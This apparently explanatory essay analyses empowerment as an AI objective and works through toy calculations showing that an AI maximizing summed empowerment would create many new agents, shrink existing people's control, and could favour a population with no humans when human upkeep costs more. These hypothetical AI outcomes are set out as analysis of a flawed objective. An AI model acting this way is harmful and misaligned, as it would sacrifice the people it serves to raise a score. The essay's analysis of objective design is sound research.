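# Why an AI That Maximizes Total Empowerment Would Create New Agents

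## Empowerment as an objective, and how a population enters it

In AI research, empowerment measures how much an agent can control what happens next. An agent is anything that an objective treats as choosing actions that affect later states of the world, which may include people, animals and robots. Some researchers propose that an AI should maximize the empowerment of others, especially people, so that it can help them without having to know what they want. Such an AI can give existing people more control, but it can also change the population of agents. If its objective is total empowerment, the sum over all agents, then adding an agent with some control raises the total, as long as the new agent takes less control from the others than it has itself.

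### Control, measured in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, three computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, introduced the measure in *Empowerment* (2005). They wanted a single quantity that could guide any organism or machine, whatever its body or task. They observed that sugar around a bacterium, social status among chimpanzees and money in a bank account all widen the range of things an agent can do. Counting the available actions would be a poor measure of that range, since several actions may have the same result and one action may have different results on different occasions. They therefore used information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable lines, and treated the agent's actions as the message sent and what its sensors register some steps later as the message received.

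Mutual information is the amount that the received message reveals, on average, about the one sent. With a for an action, s for a later sensor reading and p for probability, it is

I(A; S) = sum over all a and s of p(a) · p(s|a) · log2[ p(s|a) / p(s) ]

and its unit is the bit, the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The fraction compares how likely a reading is after a particular action with how likely it is overall. If actions make no difference, the fraction is always 1, its logarithm is 0, and the agent has conveyed nothing. Mutual information also depends on the sender's habits, because someone who only ever sends one message reveals nothing, however good the line. Channel capacity removes the habits: it is the highest mutual information that any way of choosing messages could achieve. An agent's empowerment is the capacity of the channel from its next few actions to its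 later sensor readings:

E = maximum over p(a) of I(A; S)

Suppose a person can reliably bring about any one of 8 outcomes. If she picks each with probability 1/8, every outcome has an overall probability of 1/8, which rises to 1 once she has taken the matching action. The fraction is therefore 1 divided by 1/8, or 8, for every outcome, and log2 8 = 3. No other way of choosing yields more, so she has 3 bits of empowerment, the same as someone who makes three separate two-way choices. In general, reliable control over k distinct outcomes gives log2 k bits, so going from one possible outcome to two adds one bit, and so does going from 8 to 16. Unreliable control gives less. If there are two buttons and two results, and each button produces its intended result nine times in ten and the other result otherwise, the formula gives about 0.53 bits instead of 1.

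Because the definition takes a maximum, empowerment measures what an agent could do, regardless of what it actually does. A companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005), calculates it for a simulated agent on an endless grid that can step in four directions or stay put. The agent can reach 5 cells in one step, 13 in two and 61 in five, which gives it about 2.3, 3.7 and 5.9 bits of empowerment. An immovable box nearby lowers the five-step figure slightly because it blocks some paths. A box that the agent can push raises the figure to as much as 7.8 bits, because the agent can also decide where the box ends up. That gain disappears if the agent cannot sense the box.

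Two properties of empowerment matter once many agents are involved. First, it cannot fall below zero, however bad an agent's situation is. The survey *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) treats an agent with zero empowerment as equivalent to a dead one. Second, one can compute it for any agent whose interactions with the world can be described in probabilities. This generality was attractive for a theory of animal behaviour, but it also means that the formula includes no test of whether the agent is a person.

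### From an agent's own drive to an aim on behalf of others

Researchers first treated an agent's empowerment as a motive for that same agent. Salge and colleagues hypothesized that evolved organisms, when they have no specific goal, behave as if they were maximizing their own empowerment. The Hertfordshire group also used empowerment to design bodies. Klyubin and colleagues ran an evolutionary search that adapted an agent's sensors and actuators, scoring each design by its empowerment. If such a score includes some penalty for sensing, an animal in permanent darkness loses its eyes unless it can produce flashes that the eyes detect.

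Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, applied the measure to a robot's human partner. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws require a robot to avoid harming humans, to obey them and to preserve itself, but words such as "harm" are hard to translate into anything a robot can compute. A robot can, at least in simple settings, estimate how much control its partner has and act to maintain it. An injury that leaves the partner unable to move reduces this control, which is measured in bits, so the robot can detect the loss without a definition of injury. Salge and Polani did not offer this as a complete ethics for robots, and they regarded it as secondary to the robot's job.

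Jacob Cannell's essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) proposes a much bolder version, in which a safe AI need not learn human values in detail and "simply needs to empower us". The argument rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that more knowledge, health, wealth and influence help with almost any long-term goal. If so, an AI that secures these things for people serves their goals without knowing what they are, even if those goals change. On this account, a selfish AI and an altruistic one can have nearly the same design. Both predict possible futures and estimate how empowered someone would be in each, but they differ in whose empowerment they estimate.

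One reader objected in the comments that such an AI would want people to accumulate resources and never spend them. Cannell accepted that the objective favours saving, and suggested relying on learned human values for the short term. The essay also lists difficulties with the original formula. One is that an agent facing a mirror has great influence over what it sees but no more power over the world than before. Partly for this reason, many later authors measure the channel from actions to states of the world instead of to sensors. Another difficulty is that the formula includes actions a person could perform but could never find. Some sequence of keystrokes would give anyone control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, and a naive calculation of channel capacity counts that money as already theirs.

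Experiments with helpers of this kind have been small. Cannell describes work by Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques in which an artificial assistant increased the number of states that another agent, the leader, could reach. The assistant opened a door for the leader and, if it planned far enough ahead, got out of the way. When it planned less far ahead, it blocked the leader's path to keep the leader out of a tunnel with few options. Myers, Ellis, Levine and colleagues extended the idea to more complex environments in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024). Their assistant maximizes how much a human's actions influence what happens.

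These assistants each serve one human or one leader. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and the independent researcher Ram Potham described the earlier proposals as efforts to empower individual humans and set out an objective for an AI that deals with a whole group. They revised it in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), deriving most of the formulas from explicit axioms.

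To measure a person's power, Heitzig and Potham's AI estimates, for each goal she might have, the probability that she would achieve it, given her mistakes, her beliefs and the likely behaviour of others, with a discount for delay. A fortune behind a password she doesn't know would therefore add almost nothing to her power. The AI then combines these estimates over all possible goals, giving extra weight to reliable success, and takes the logarithm. Someone who can attain any one of k goals for certain again has log2 k bits, so the person with 8 reliable outcomes still has 3. The two measures differ when people make mistakes. An AI that maximized channel capacity would offer as many options as possible, while Heitzig and Potham show that theirs would stop adding options once the extra mistakes outweighed the extra choice.

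### Aggregation rules and counted sets

To score a population's empowerment, a designer must choose which agents to count (the counted set) and how to combine their empowerment into one score (the aggregation rule). A proposal for one robot and one human can leave both unstated.

Three people with 3 bits of empowerment each have a total of 9 bits and an average of 3. As long as the same people are counted, the sum and the average rank any two situations the same way, because the average is the sum divided by a constant. If a fourth person with 1 bit is added and the others keep their 3 bits, the total rises to 10 bits and the average falls to 2.5. An experiment with a fixed set of agents therefore cannot show whether its designer chose the sum or the average, although the two choices would give an AI opposite incentives once it could add agents.

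The plain sum is the simplest reading of "empower everyone", but neither of the broader proposals is committed to it. Cannell's essay contains no formula for combining the empowerment of many people. Heitzig and Potham adopt a rule that gives the least powerful people the most weight, and their axioms exclude a plain sum, which counts a bit of empowerment the same whether it goes to the most powerful person or the least. The incentive to create agents therefore follows from one natural way to complete the idea, and is not known to arise from every objective called empowerment.

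Heitzig and Potham count the humans in the AI's model of the world. The AI's actions change what these humans can do, but nothing in their model adds or removes a human. The paper comes closest to a changing population in an axiom requiring that adding a human with unlimited power leave the score unchanged. This axiom constrains the form of the formula, and the AI has no action that adds such a human.

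Cannell leaves the set much more open. He answers "Maybe yes" to whether the AI would also work for animals, aliens, the dead, fictional beings or the earth as a whole, depending on how broadly the AI recognizes agency. He also describes agency as layered. The two hemispheres of a brain can behave as separate agents when surgeons cut the connection between them, and a company with thousands of employees can behave as one agent. The number of agents therefore depends partly on where the AI draws the boundaries between them, and that number affects a sum over agents more than it affects a measure for one person.

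Cannell writes that an AI that aims to empower a narrow list of specific humans might seek to end reproduction, because children use resources that could otherwise go to the people on the list. This tendency weakens as the target widens to humanity in general. Cannell also finds it plausible that the AI would want people to move their minds onto computers and the biological population to shrink. Maximizing the same measure can therefore lead to fewer humans or to more agents, depending on whose empowerment is counted, and Cannell does not work out in the essay where the balance lies.

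Heitzig and Potham acknowledged the problem in 2025, writing that in very large settings, questions of population ethics and of who counts as human "might arise", as with any other approach to making AI safe. In their 2026 paper, they write that such issues "are likely to arise", similar to those in welfare theory. Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different individuals, or different numbers of them, exist. A sum of empowerment closely parallels the total view in population ethics, which ranks outcomes by the sum of welfare. The question of who counts as human has no such close parallel, and it becomes pressing if an AI can make copies of minds or beings that only partly resemble people. They don't pursue either question further in either paper.

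The limited evidence about the incentive consists of formulas, toy models and philosophical argument. The learning experiment in Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper placed one robot and one human in a small grid, where a locked door separated the human from the rest of the grid. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, open the door and step aside, without any information about where the human wanted to go. This supports the claim that maximizing someone's power can produce helpful behaviour in a world simple enough to tabulate. The experiment did not test what the robot would do if it could bring a second human into the grid. The evolutionary searches of Klyubin and colleagues are more relevant in one respect, because they used empowerment to choose among designs for an agent, but they only ever designed a single agent.

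The system could not create an agent in any of these experiments or in those by Franzmeyer and colleagues. The conclusion that an empowerment-maximizing AI would multiply agents therefore comes from comparing the scores of possible outcomes. Given assumptions about costs and about how agents affect one another, this comparison can show which outcome scores highest under an objective, but not whether a trained system would discover that outcome and pursue it. That depends on how hard the system maximizes. Heitzig and Potham design their AI to favour higher-scoring actions without always taking the highest-scoring one, partly because they expect any formula for power to miss something important.

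## Why a sum of empowerment rewards new agents, and how many it would create

In a given state of the world, total empowerment is the sum

S = E1 + E2 + ... + EN

with one term for each of the N agents that exist in that state. An AI that ranks states by S can find a better one by making a term larger, which means helping someone, or by bringing about a state with more terms. A bit gained either way raises S by the same amount.

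### What one more agent adds and takes away

A new agent brings its own bits of control into the sum, and two losses count against them. The newcomer may interfere with other agents, whose control shrinks because its actions affect the same states as theirs. It also uses resources that could have empowered someone else. So

change in S = newcomer's bits − bits others lose through interference − bits its resources would have bought elsewhere

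and an AI that maximizes S has an incentive to create the agent whenever the result is positive.

The incentive to create agents depends on four conditions. The AI must have some action that brings agents into existence, and S must sum over whoever exists in the later state. If the designer instead fixes a list of people at the start, S leaves out the newcomer's own bits and counts only the bits that people on the list lose. That is why Cannell thought an AI serving a narrow list of people might seek to end reproduction. The newcomer must also pass the designer's test of agency. Finally, creating agents must yield more bits per unit of resource than the best available way of helping existing ones. If the AI could cure paralysis with few resources, it would raise S faster by curing people than by adding them, so the incentive to create agents grows as efficient ways of helping run out.

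In a hypothetical example, an AI distributes 1,000 units of a resource such as energy. Each agent needs 1 unit to exist, and r further units give it log2(1 + r) bits of control. Agents do not interfere with one another. If ten people share the resource equally, each gets 100 units and has 99 left after using 1 to exist. Each person therefore has log2(1 + 99) = 6.64 bits of control, and the total is 66.4 bits.

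If the AI adds an eleventh agent and again divides everything equally, each share falls to 90.9 units and each agent has 6.51 bits. The ten original people lose 0.14 bits each, or 1.4 in all, but the new agent adds 6.5, so the total rises by about 5.1 bits. The gain is this large because one of the original people would need another 100 units to gain one more bit, whereas a new agent gets its first bit from 2 units, one for upkeep and one to use.

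### Where the scale starts

Empowerment, as Klyubin and colleagues introduced it, never falls below 0, because one way of choosing actions is to do the same thing every time, which conveys 0 bits. A new agent can therefore lower the total only by reducing the empowerment of others. A prisoner in a bare cell who can only switch a lamp on or off adds 1 bit, no matter how miserable she is.

If the population is fixed, it doesn't matter where zero is on the scale. Subtracting 2 bits from each of ten people lowers the total by 20 in every state, so the ranking of states stays the same. If the population can vary, the same subtraction can reverse the ranking. Ten people with 6.64 bits each have a total of 66, and 500 agents with 1 bit each have a total of 500. After the subtraction, the totals are 46 and −500. In welfare economics, zero usually marks a life that is neither worth living nor worth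 avoiding, and a bad enough life falls below it. The zero of channel capacity comes from information theory and involves no judgement about whether an agent is better off existing.

Two versions of the same alternative measure show that the result can depend heavily on a technical choice. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham square the probability of achieving each goal before adding up and taking the logarithm, to give reliable success extra weight. Suppose that exactly one of 8 outcomes will occur and that each is a possible goal. A person with full control still has 3 bits. If one outcome is bound to happen whatever she does, the squares add up to 1 and she has 0 bits. If chance picks the outcome and she has no influence, each goal has probability 1/8, the squares add up to 1/8, and she has −3 bits. This version therefore gives a helpless person a higher score when the outcome is certain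 than when it is random.

Heitzig and Potham do not add these figures across people. If another designer did, a newcomer would raise the total only when her control outweighed the uncertainty around her. Someone with two buttons that each produce the intended one of two results nine times in ten would add about 0.7 bits. If the buttons worked only seven times in ten, she would subtract 0.03 bits, although her channel capacity would still be positive, at 0.12 bits. This would restrain the AI somewhat, but it could meet the requirement by placing newcomers in very simple, predictable surroundings, such as a small simulated world in which every button works.

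The 2026 version removes even this restraint. In it, Heitzig and Potham adopt an axiom they call Coverage, under which every possible state of the world fulfils at least one of a person's possible goals. That goal counts in full, so the sum of squares is at least 1 and her power is at least 0. Whether a powerless newcomer in a chaotic world would lower the total across people or leave it unchanged thus depends on how a designer specifies the set of goals. It does not depend in either version on whether her life would be good for her.

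### Why the first bits are the cheapest

Each additional bit of empowerment doubles the number of outcomes an agent can choose among, so an agent with 40 bits can choose among about 1.1 trillion. That agent needs another 1.1 trillion outcomes to gain one more bit, while a new agent adds one bit to the total with only two outcomes to choose between.

The logarithm makes sense within a single life because it makes independent choices add up. A person with two independent light switches can produce four combinations, or 2 bits, one for each switch. Heitzig and Potham derive the logarithm partly from an axiom that requires a person's power in two unrelated parts of the world to be the sum of her power in each.

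If agents do not interfere with each other, the numbers of outcomes they control multiply, so the sum of their bits is the logarithm of the number of outcomes they control jointly. Ten people with 6.64 bits each can jointly settle which of about 2^66 outcomes occurs, and 500 agents with 1 bit each can settle which of 2^500 occurs. If we treat each population as one large agent, the second has more control over the world. This is probably the best argument for the sum as a measure, but it is a weak argument for maximizing the sum on people's behalf, because each member of the second population can only choose between two options, and joint control is of little use to them unless they can coordinate.

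### How many agents 1,000 units would support

In the example, the total first rises and then falls as the population grows. A hundred agents have 3.32 bits each, or 332 in total. With 250 agents, each has 2 bits and the total is 500. With 500 agents, each has 1 bit and the total is also 500. At 1,000 agents, upkeep uses up everything and the total is 0. The total peaks at 531 bits with about 368 agents, who have 1.44 bits each. That is eight times the total for the original ten people. Any population between 250 and 500 reaches at least 94 per cent of the maximum.

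The peak follows from a general condition. Let R be the amount of resource, c the upkeep of one agent and E(r) the control that r further units provide. If all agents receive the same amount, each uses c + r units, so there are R / (c + r) of them and

S = R · E(r) / (c + r)

To maximize the total, an AI must therefore maximize the bits produced per unit of resource, with upkeep included in the cost. Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives

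E′(r) · (c + r) = E(r)

where E′(r) is the extra control per unit that an agent would get from slightly more resource. The right-hand side is what a newcomer contributes. The left-hand side is what its c + r units would contribute if the AI spread them thinly over everyone else. As long as the right-hand side is larger, another agent raises the total.

With an upkeep of 1 and a logarithmic E, the left-hand side is 1 / ln 2, or about 1.44 bits, at every population size. The eleventh agent reduced the first ten people's total empowerment by roughly this amount, and the 501st would do the same to the first 500. The newcomer adds 6.5 bits of its own in the first case but just under 1 in the second, so the total would fall in the second. Creating agents stops raising the total when each agent has 1.44 bits. Each agent then uses e units, about 2.72, so the population is 1,000 / 2.72, or 368.

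R does not appear in the condition. If the AI had 10,000 units instead of 1,000, the best population would be about 3,680 agents, still with 1.44 bits of empowerment each. Once a population has reached its best size, the AI would use any further resources to create more agents, and none to make anyone more powerful.

Upkeep, by contrast, matters a great deal:

| Upkeep per agent | Best number of agents | Bits each | Total bits |
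|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 7 | 5.5 | 38 |
| 9 | 64 | 2.9 | 188 |
| 1 | 368 | 1.44 | 531 |
| 0.1 | about 1,730 | 0.57 | 975 |
| 0.01 | about 6,460 | 0.19 | 1,260 |

When an agent needs many resources for upkeep, it is worth equipping well, because the AI must cover that upkeep before the agent adds any control to the total. When upkeep is close to zero, the AI does better to create another agent than to give an existing one more resources. As upkeep approaches zero, the best number of agents grows without limit and each agent's control approaches zero. The total here approaches a limit of 1,443 bits, because even the first units of resources an agent receives yield at most 1.44 bits each.

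The top row shows that maximizing a sum can also favor fewer agents. With an upkeep of 99 units per person, ten people would have 1 unit left each and a total of 10 bits, while seven people would have a total of 38 bits. An AI maximizing the total would then gain if three people disappeared. For the original ten with 100 units each, however, upkeep has to be very high before the AI loses its incentive to add an eleventh agent. Adding one still raises the total when upkeep is 67 units per person, and first lowers it at about 68.

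### What happens to the people already there

Suppose ten people begin with 6.64 bits of empowerment each, and the AI creates enough new agents to maximize the total, sharing everything equally. Each of the ten ends up with 1.44 bits, which means choosing among fewer than 3 outcomes instead of 100. Together they lose 52 bits, while the 358 newcomers add 516 bits. The formula has no term for what a person had before, so the loss only offsets part of a much larger gain.

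The sum has no term for a person's continued existence either. The 100 units that give one person 6.64 bits could instead support 37 new agents with a combined 53 bits. If an AI took one person's 100 units to create those agents, she would die without upkeep, but the total would rise by more than 46 bits. The total would be almost as high if the AI left her alive with 2.72 units and created 36 agents with the rest, so in this version of the example the sum gives no particular reason to kill anyone. All ten original people can be among the final 368.

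That changes if people need more resources to stay alive than the new agents do. Suppose that each human needs 9 units for upkeep and each new agent needs 1. At the best allocation, a human would receive the same 1.72 units beyond upkeep as everybody else and have the same 1.44 bits, but would use 10.72 units in total. Those units could support almost four new agents, with 5.7 bits between them. Keeping a human therefore lowers the total by about 4.2 bits, and the total is highest when the population has no humans. This follows even if the AI has no hostility towards people, because the resources they use would yield more bits if they went to new agents.

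Cannell touched on a mild form of this in the discussion below his essay. A reader asked how an empowering AI would respond to a person who, after centuries of life, wanted to give up all power and die. Cannell replied that an AI devoted to empowering only that person would never want this, but that an AI empowering all of humanity might accept some such deaths, since they would not lower the total much. He was writing about deaths that people choose, but the same arithmetic applies to deaths they do not choose. In a population of billions, one person's bits are a tiny part of the sum, and the resources she leaves behind offset some or all of the loss. Some other part of the objective would have to protect individuals.

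### The same sum in the economics of population

Economists have studied this kind of problem for more than a century as "optimum population". Arrhenius and Campbell's *The Problem of Optimal Population Size* defines the optimum as the number of people that maximizes value under given limits on resources. Classical theory took value to mean economic output, and most writers today take it to mean human wellbeing. The calculation above fits the same definition, with value measured in bits of control.

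The philosopher Henry Sidgwick had stated the principle by 1874, in *The Methods of Ethics*. Utilitarians hold that one should produce as much happiness as possible, but Sidgwick observed that they had overlooked what this implies when the size of the population can change. If additional people are happy on the whole, utilitarians must weigh that happiness against whatever the rest lose. Population should therefore grow past the point where average happiness is highest, until the number of people multiplied by their average happiness is as large as possible. Sidgwick conceded that such an exact rule would look absurd to common sense, because any real estimate must be rough, but he thought that rough estimates improve when people keep the exact calculation in mind.

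His argument needed the premise that life contains more pleasure than pain on average. He defended it by pointing out that most people act as if death were one of the worst evils. The argument doesn't need this premise when applied to a sum of channel capacities, because channel capacity is never negative.

The economist A. B. Atkinson put Sidgwick's rule into symbols in *Optimum population, welfare economics, and inequality* (2012). If C is total consumption, N the number of people and U the utility each gets from an equal share, then a planet is too full when U(C/N) is less than U′(C/N) · C/N. At the optimum, the two are equal. The same condition applies to the best number of agents, with C standing for upkeep and further resources together.

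Atkinson's illustration uses the same curve. He took utility to be the natural logarithm of consumption and set its zero at $1.25 a day, then the international line for extreme poverty. The optimum consumption per person is e times that level, or $3.40 a day, just as each agent in the example ends up with e times its upkeep. Average world consumption was more than seven times $3.40, so on these assumptions, with total consumption held fixed, there was room for more than seven times as many people. Atkinson spent much of the paper on what the calculation leaves out and declined to say whether the planet was full.

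One omission is inequality. With logarithmic utility, an unequal distribution lowers average utility and so reduces the best number of agents. In the example with 1,000 units, if half the agents always receive 50 per cent more than an equal share and the other half 50 per cent less, the best number falls from 368 to about 319. An AI that could not control how agents divide resources among themselves would therefore have reason to create somewhat fewer of them.

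The example also leaves out what new people produce. In 1955, James Meade measured the cost of an additional person as what that person consumes minus what they produce. Atkinson, following the economist Partha Dasgupta, calls the resulting condition the Sidgwick–Meade Rule. For agents, this means that whatever a newcomer produces reduces its effective upkeep. If each agent in the example needs 1 unit of upkeep and produces 0.9, its effective upkeep is 0.1, and the best number of agents is about 1,730 instead of 368. If each agent produces more than its upkeep, no number is best, because every newcomer adds to the resources that the others can share, and the total grows until something other than resources stops it. Atkinson notes that people will contribute less to production once machines do conventional work, which makes the best number of people smaller. The same change would give an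 AI that can create either more reason to create machines rather than people.

Dasgupta's 2016 paper *Birth and Death* describes how the best standard of living depends on aversion to risk and inequality, which economists represent by a utility curve that flattens as consumption rises. Stronger aversion lowers the best standard, which in the limit approaches the point at which life has no net value. Maskin's *Commentary on Partha Dasgupta’s Birth and Death* explains that if the curve flattens quickly, raising people much above that point adds little to their utility but uses resources that could support many others. Derek Parfit gave the name Repugnant Conclusion to a version of this result, in which a huge population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller, very happy one.

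Maskin doubts the usual grounds for assuming such a curve. Aversion to inequality concerns how a society combines different people's utilities, and a plain sum excludes it. Aversion to risk concerns gambles, and the problem involves none. Individual wellbeing may flatten for other reasons, but someone would have to show that it does. With empowerment, part of the flattening comes from the unit, regardless of attitudes to risk or inequality. If the number of outcomes a person controls grows in proportion to her resources, her empowerment in bits grows with the logarithm of those resources.

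Some critics reject the calculation at its first step. John Q (2026), in *Utilitarianism*, argues that Sidgwick led utilitarianism away from its founders, who supported limits on population. On this reading, Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill wanted policies that served the existing community and the children who would actually be born to it, and gave no weight to hypothetical extra people who might raise a total. Chris Bertram objected in the comments that no clear line separates the two groups, because choices, including policies, affect who will be born. John Q replied that a couple deciding whether to have a child should give the child equal weight when they imagine the family with it, but have nobody else to consider when they imagine the family without it. This is an argument against a duty to create people to raise a total, but it doesn't yet give an AI a formula. The couple must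 still compare a family of three with a family of four, and a sum and an average can rank the two differently.

### If control grows faster than the logarithm

All the numbers in the example depend on the assumption that r units of resource give log2(1 + r) bits, which there are reasons to doubt. In both of their papers, Heitzig and Potham consider an AI that divides resources between two people, and they say power could plausibly grow in proportion to money if people pay others to make independent choices in their favour. Each hired choice between two options doubles the number of outcomes the employer controls, which adds one bit. A hundred hired choices would add 100 bits, whereas the logarithm gives fewer than 7 for 100 units of resource. Machines could have the same effect, since the owner of 100 independent on-off switches can set them in 2^100 ways.

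Suppose each unit beyond upkeep gives exactly 1 bit. N agents have 1,000 − N units left after upkeep, so the total is 1,000 − N bits. Ten people have a total of 990 bits, the 368 agents of the earlier optimum have 632, and one agent with everything has 999. The AI no longer has an incentive to create agents, but it now has an incentive to save upkeep by having as few as possible, which would concentrate power.

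Strict proportionality is hard to sustain, however. Employees have to exist before anyone can hire them, they need upkeep, they count as agents themselves, and their control overlaps with their employer's. Switches avoid these complications, but their owner can perform only a limited number of different action sequences, and channel capacity cannot exceed the logarithm of that number. The simulated agent on a grid has five possible moves, so it has 5^n sequences of n actions and at most 2.32 bits per action, however much machinery responds to it. A person can likewise give only a limited number of distinct instructions in a day, and mistakes lower the useful limit further.

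A more realistic curve might therefore rise in proportion to resources and then go flat. If each unit beyond upkeep gives 1 bit up to a ceiling of 20, ten people reach the ceiling with 21 units each, including 1 for upkeep. Together they use 210 units and have 200 bits. The remaining 790 units can't give them more control, so only new agents can raise the total. The best population is about 48, with a total of 952 bits. The existing people lose almost nothing in this case, since nearly all the newcomers live on resources that the original ten could not use.

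Curves between the logarithm and a straight line give intermediate answers. If control is the square root of r, the best population with an upkeep of 1 is 500 agents with 1 bit each. If control is r raised to the power 0.9, the best population is 100. The original ten people are the best population only at a power of 0.99, where doubling an agent's usable resources almost doubles its bits. Atkinson makes a related point about utility, which is that any population, however small, can be the best one under a suitable curve that never falls and never steepens. The figure of 368 therefore depends on one assumed curve and is not a forecast.

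The shape of the curve affects how many agents the AI would create more than whether it would create any. Adding an agent raises the total whenever an extra unit gives existing agents fewer bits than their average per unit, including the units used for upkeep. Very low upkeep makes this likely even for curves that are almost straight. At a power of 0.99, cutting upkeep from 1 unit to 0.01 raises the population that maximizes the total from ten agents to 1,000.

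## Agents in a shared world: when a newcomer reduces the control of others

In the 1,000-unit example, 368 agents reach a total of 531 bits because each controls something that no other agent can affect. People who share a house or a road rarely have such exclusive control. When agents act on the same things, adding up their scores can count the same control twice, and a newcomer may reduce the others' control by more than it gains.

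A staircase lamp has one switch upstairs and one downstairs, and flipping either switch changes the lamp. Each person has 1 bit of control as long as the other leaves their switch alone, so measuring them separately gives a total of 2 bits. But the lamp has only two states, so together they can control only 1 bit. If each expects the other to flip at random, neither can tell what a flip will do, and both have 0 bits. The total is therefore 2, 1 or 0 bits, depending on what the designer assumes about the other person.

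*Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents* (Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, 2012) analyses an abstract version of this lamp. It describes a shared environment as a "choke point" that every agent's influence must pass through before anyone can sense it, which limits what the agents can achieve together. The paper also considers two agents on a line of tiles. Each can step left, step right or stay put, but they can't occupy the same tile. When the agents started two tiles apart, their joint empowerment was 3.17 bits, or log2 3 each. When they started side by side, it was 2.5 bits because they could collide, and coordinating their moves raised it only to 2.58.

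### Other agents' actions as noise

In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) developed a way to calculate each agent's empowerment when many agents act on a physical system at once. They used the interference channel, a model from communications engineering in which each transmitter has its own receiver but every receiver also picks up the other transmitters. An agent's actions are its signal, its own future state is its receiver, and other agents' actions are noise.

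The calculation starts from what would happen if nobody acted. It then measures how much a small push by each agent, at any moment up to a chosen horizon, would shift every agent's later state. A push's effect on the agent's own state is signal, and its effect on any other agent's state is interference. Each agent also has fixed background noise, a power budget that limits how hard it can push, and a sensor that picks out the part of its state that counts, such as an angle.

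If the other agents' plans were fixed, each agent would face an ordinary noisy channel. A standard technique called water-filling would then find its best plan, which puts most of the power into pushes that get through clearly and little or none into pushes that noise would drown out. But one agent's plan is part of the noise that the others face. The procedure therefore revises the plans one agent at a time and goes round the group until none of them changes any more. The result is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could gain by changing its plan alone. For a single variable, an agent's empowerment at that point is

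E = ½ log2[ 1 + signal power / (background noise + interference) ]

Empowerment measures what agents could do, so the plans used to calculate it are hypothetical. A newcomer therefore lowers the other agents' scores just by being able to affect them, even if it never moves.

### Two pendulums and a flock

In the first experiment by Shah and colleagues, two agents each turned the hinge of a pendulum, and an elastic tendon joined the pendulums' tips. Each agent acted to increase its control over its own angle. When one was much stronger, it tended to swing upright and stay there, while the tendon held the weaker one back. When their strengths were similar, both could reach the upright position, but each generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent. When the researchers made one agent act for the other's empowerment instead of its own, the other pendulum reached the upright position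 in many cases where it otherwise could not have. A neighbour can therefore increase an agent's control as well as reduce it.

The second experiment simulated a flock of 125 agents moving at constant speed, each tending to turn the way its neighbours were heading. When the agents followed only this tendency, they lined up, and their average empowerment fell steadily because each had less and less control over its own heading. When each agent steered to keep its own empowerment high, the average stayed much higher and the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. In a variant with 100 agents, all the others steered to empower a single leader. The leader's empowerment rose, but the others lined up with one another and gave up control over their own headings.

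Interference in the flock also faded quickly with distance. The researchers measured it in four distance bands, and agents' effect on each other was about 700 times smaller in the second-nearest band than in the nearest, and more than a trillion times smaller in the farthest. Agents far apart in the same world can therefore be almost as independent as agents in different worlds.

Neither experiment varied the number of agents to see how the total changed. An earlier paper, *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour* (Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, 2007), came closer by filling a grid with increasing numbers of agents that could not enter an occupied tile. An agent's empowerment was highest at an intermediate density, because agents could hardly move on a crowded grid and had little to perceive on an almost empty one, where their sensors registered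 only other agents. Maximizing the sum of their empowerment would favor more crowding than is best for each agent. At the density where individual empowerment peaks, one more agent barely changes what the others have and adds its own bits, so the total is still rising.

### Many agents acting on one variable

The formula above shows how severe crowding can become. Suppose K agents push on the same variable, each with power P, against background noise N. Each agent's interference is the power of the K − 1 others, so each has

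½ log2[ 1 + P / (N + (K − 1)P) ]

bits. Polyanskiy, in *A perspective on massive random-access*, uses the same expression for radio devices that transmit at once and treat one another as noise. If P is 15 times N, an agent alone has ½ log2 16, or 2 bits. The table compares a shared variable with private surroundings, where every agent keeps its 2 bits. The fourth column gives the most that the agents could convey together if an observer decoded all their signals jointly, which is ½ log2(1 + KP/N).

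| Agents | Bits each, shared variable | Sum, shared variable | Joint limit, shared variable | Sum, private surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.95 | 2.48 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.075 | 0.75 | 3.62 | 20 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.72 | 5.28 | 200 |

The second agent has 0.48 bits of empowerment but reduces the first agent's by 1.52 bits, so an AI that maximizes total empowerment would not create it. As more agents join, total empowerment approaches 1 / (2 ln 2), or about 0.72 bits.

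With weak agents, by contrast, total empowerment rises as more are added, because each one adds little interference compared with the background noise. If P is a tenth of N, one agent has 0.07 bits, ten have 0.37 in total and a hundred have 0.66, approaching the same limit of 0.72 from below. A second agent raises the total whenever P is less than about 1.6 times N. Crowding therefore discourages an AI more from adding strong agents to a shared variable than from adding weak ones, although even a very large number of weak agents has less total empowerment than one strong agent.

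The 1,000-unit example can include crowding. The University of Stuttgart's *Uplink*, a teaching page on shared radio channels, gives a lone sender log2(1 + P/N) bits, double the figure above, because a radio signal has two components. With power P = r and noise N = 1, this is the curve used in the example. If all agents act on one such variable, the AI's best population is a single agent with all the resources, which has 9.97 bits. Ten agents have 1.5 bits in total, and the 368 agents who had 531 bits in private surroundings have 1.44.

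Annapureddy and Veeravalli (2008), in *Gaussian Interference Networks*, proved that when interference is weak enough, treating everyone else as noise gives two senders with separate receivers the highest possible total capacity. When interference is strong, agents can do much better by coordinating. Cadambe and Jafar (2007), in *Interference Alignment and Spatial Degrees of Freedom*, showed that senders can shape their signals so that all the unwanted ones overlap at each receiver and leave half of the channel clear. With strong signals, each sender then keeps about half the capacity it would have alone, even with a hundred others in range. This works only if the paths from senders to receivers differ and everyone knows them. If all the paths are identical, as with a single shared variable, the gain disappears.

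### Why the sum rewards isolation

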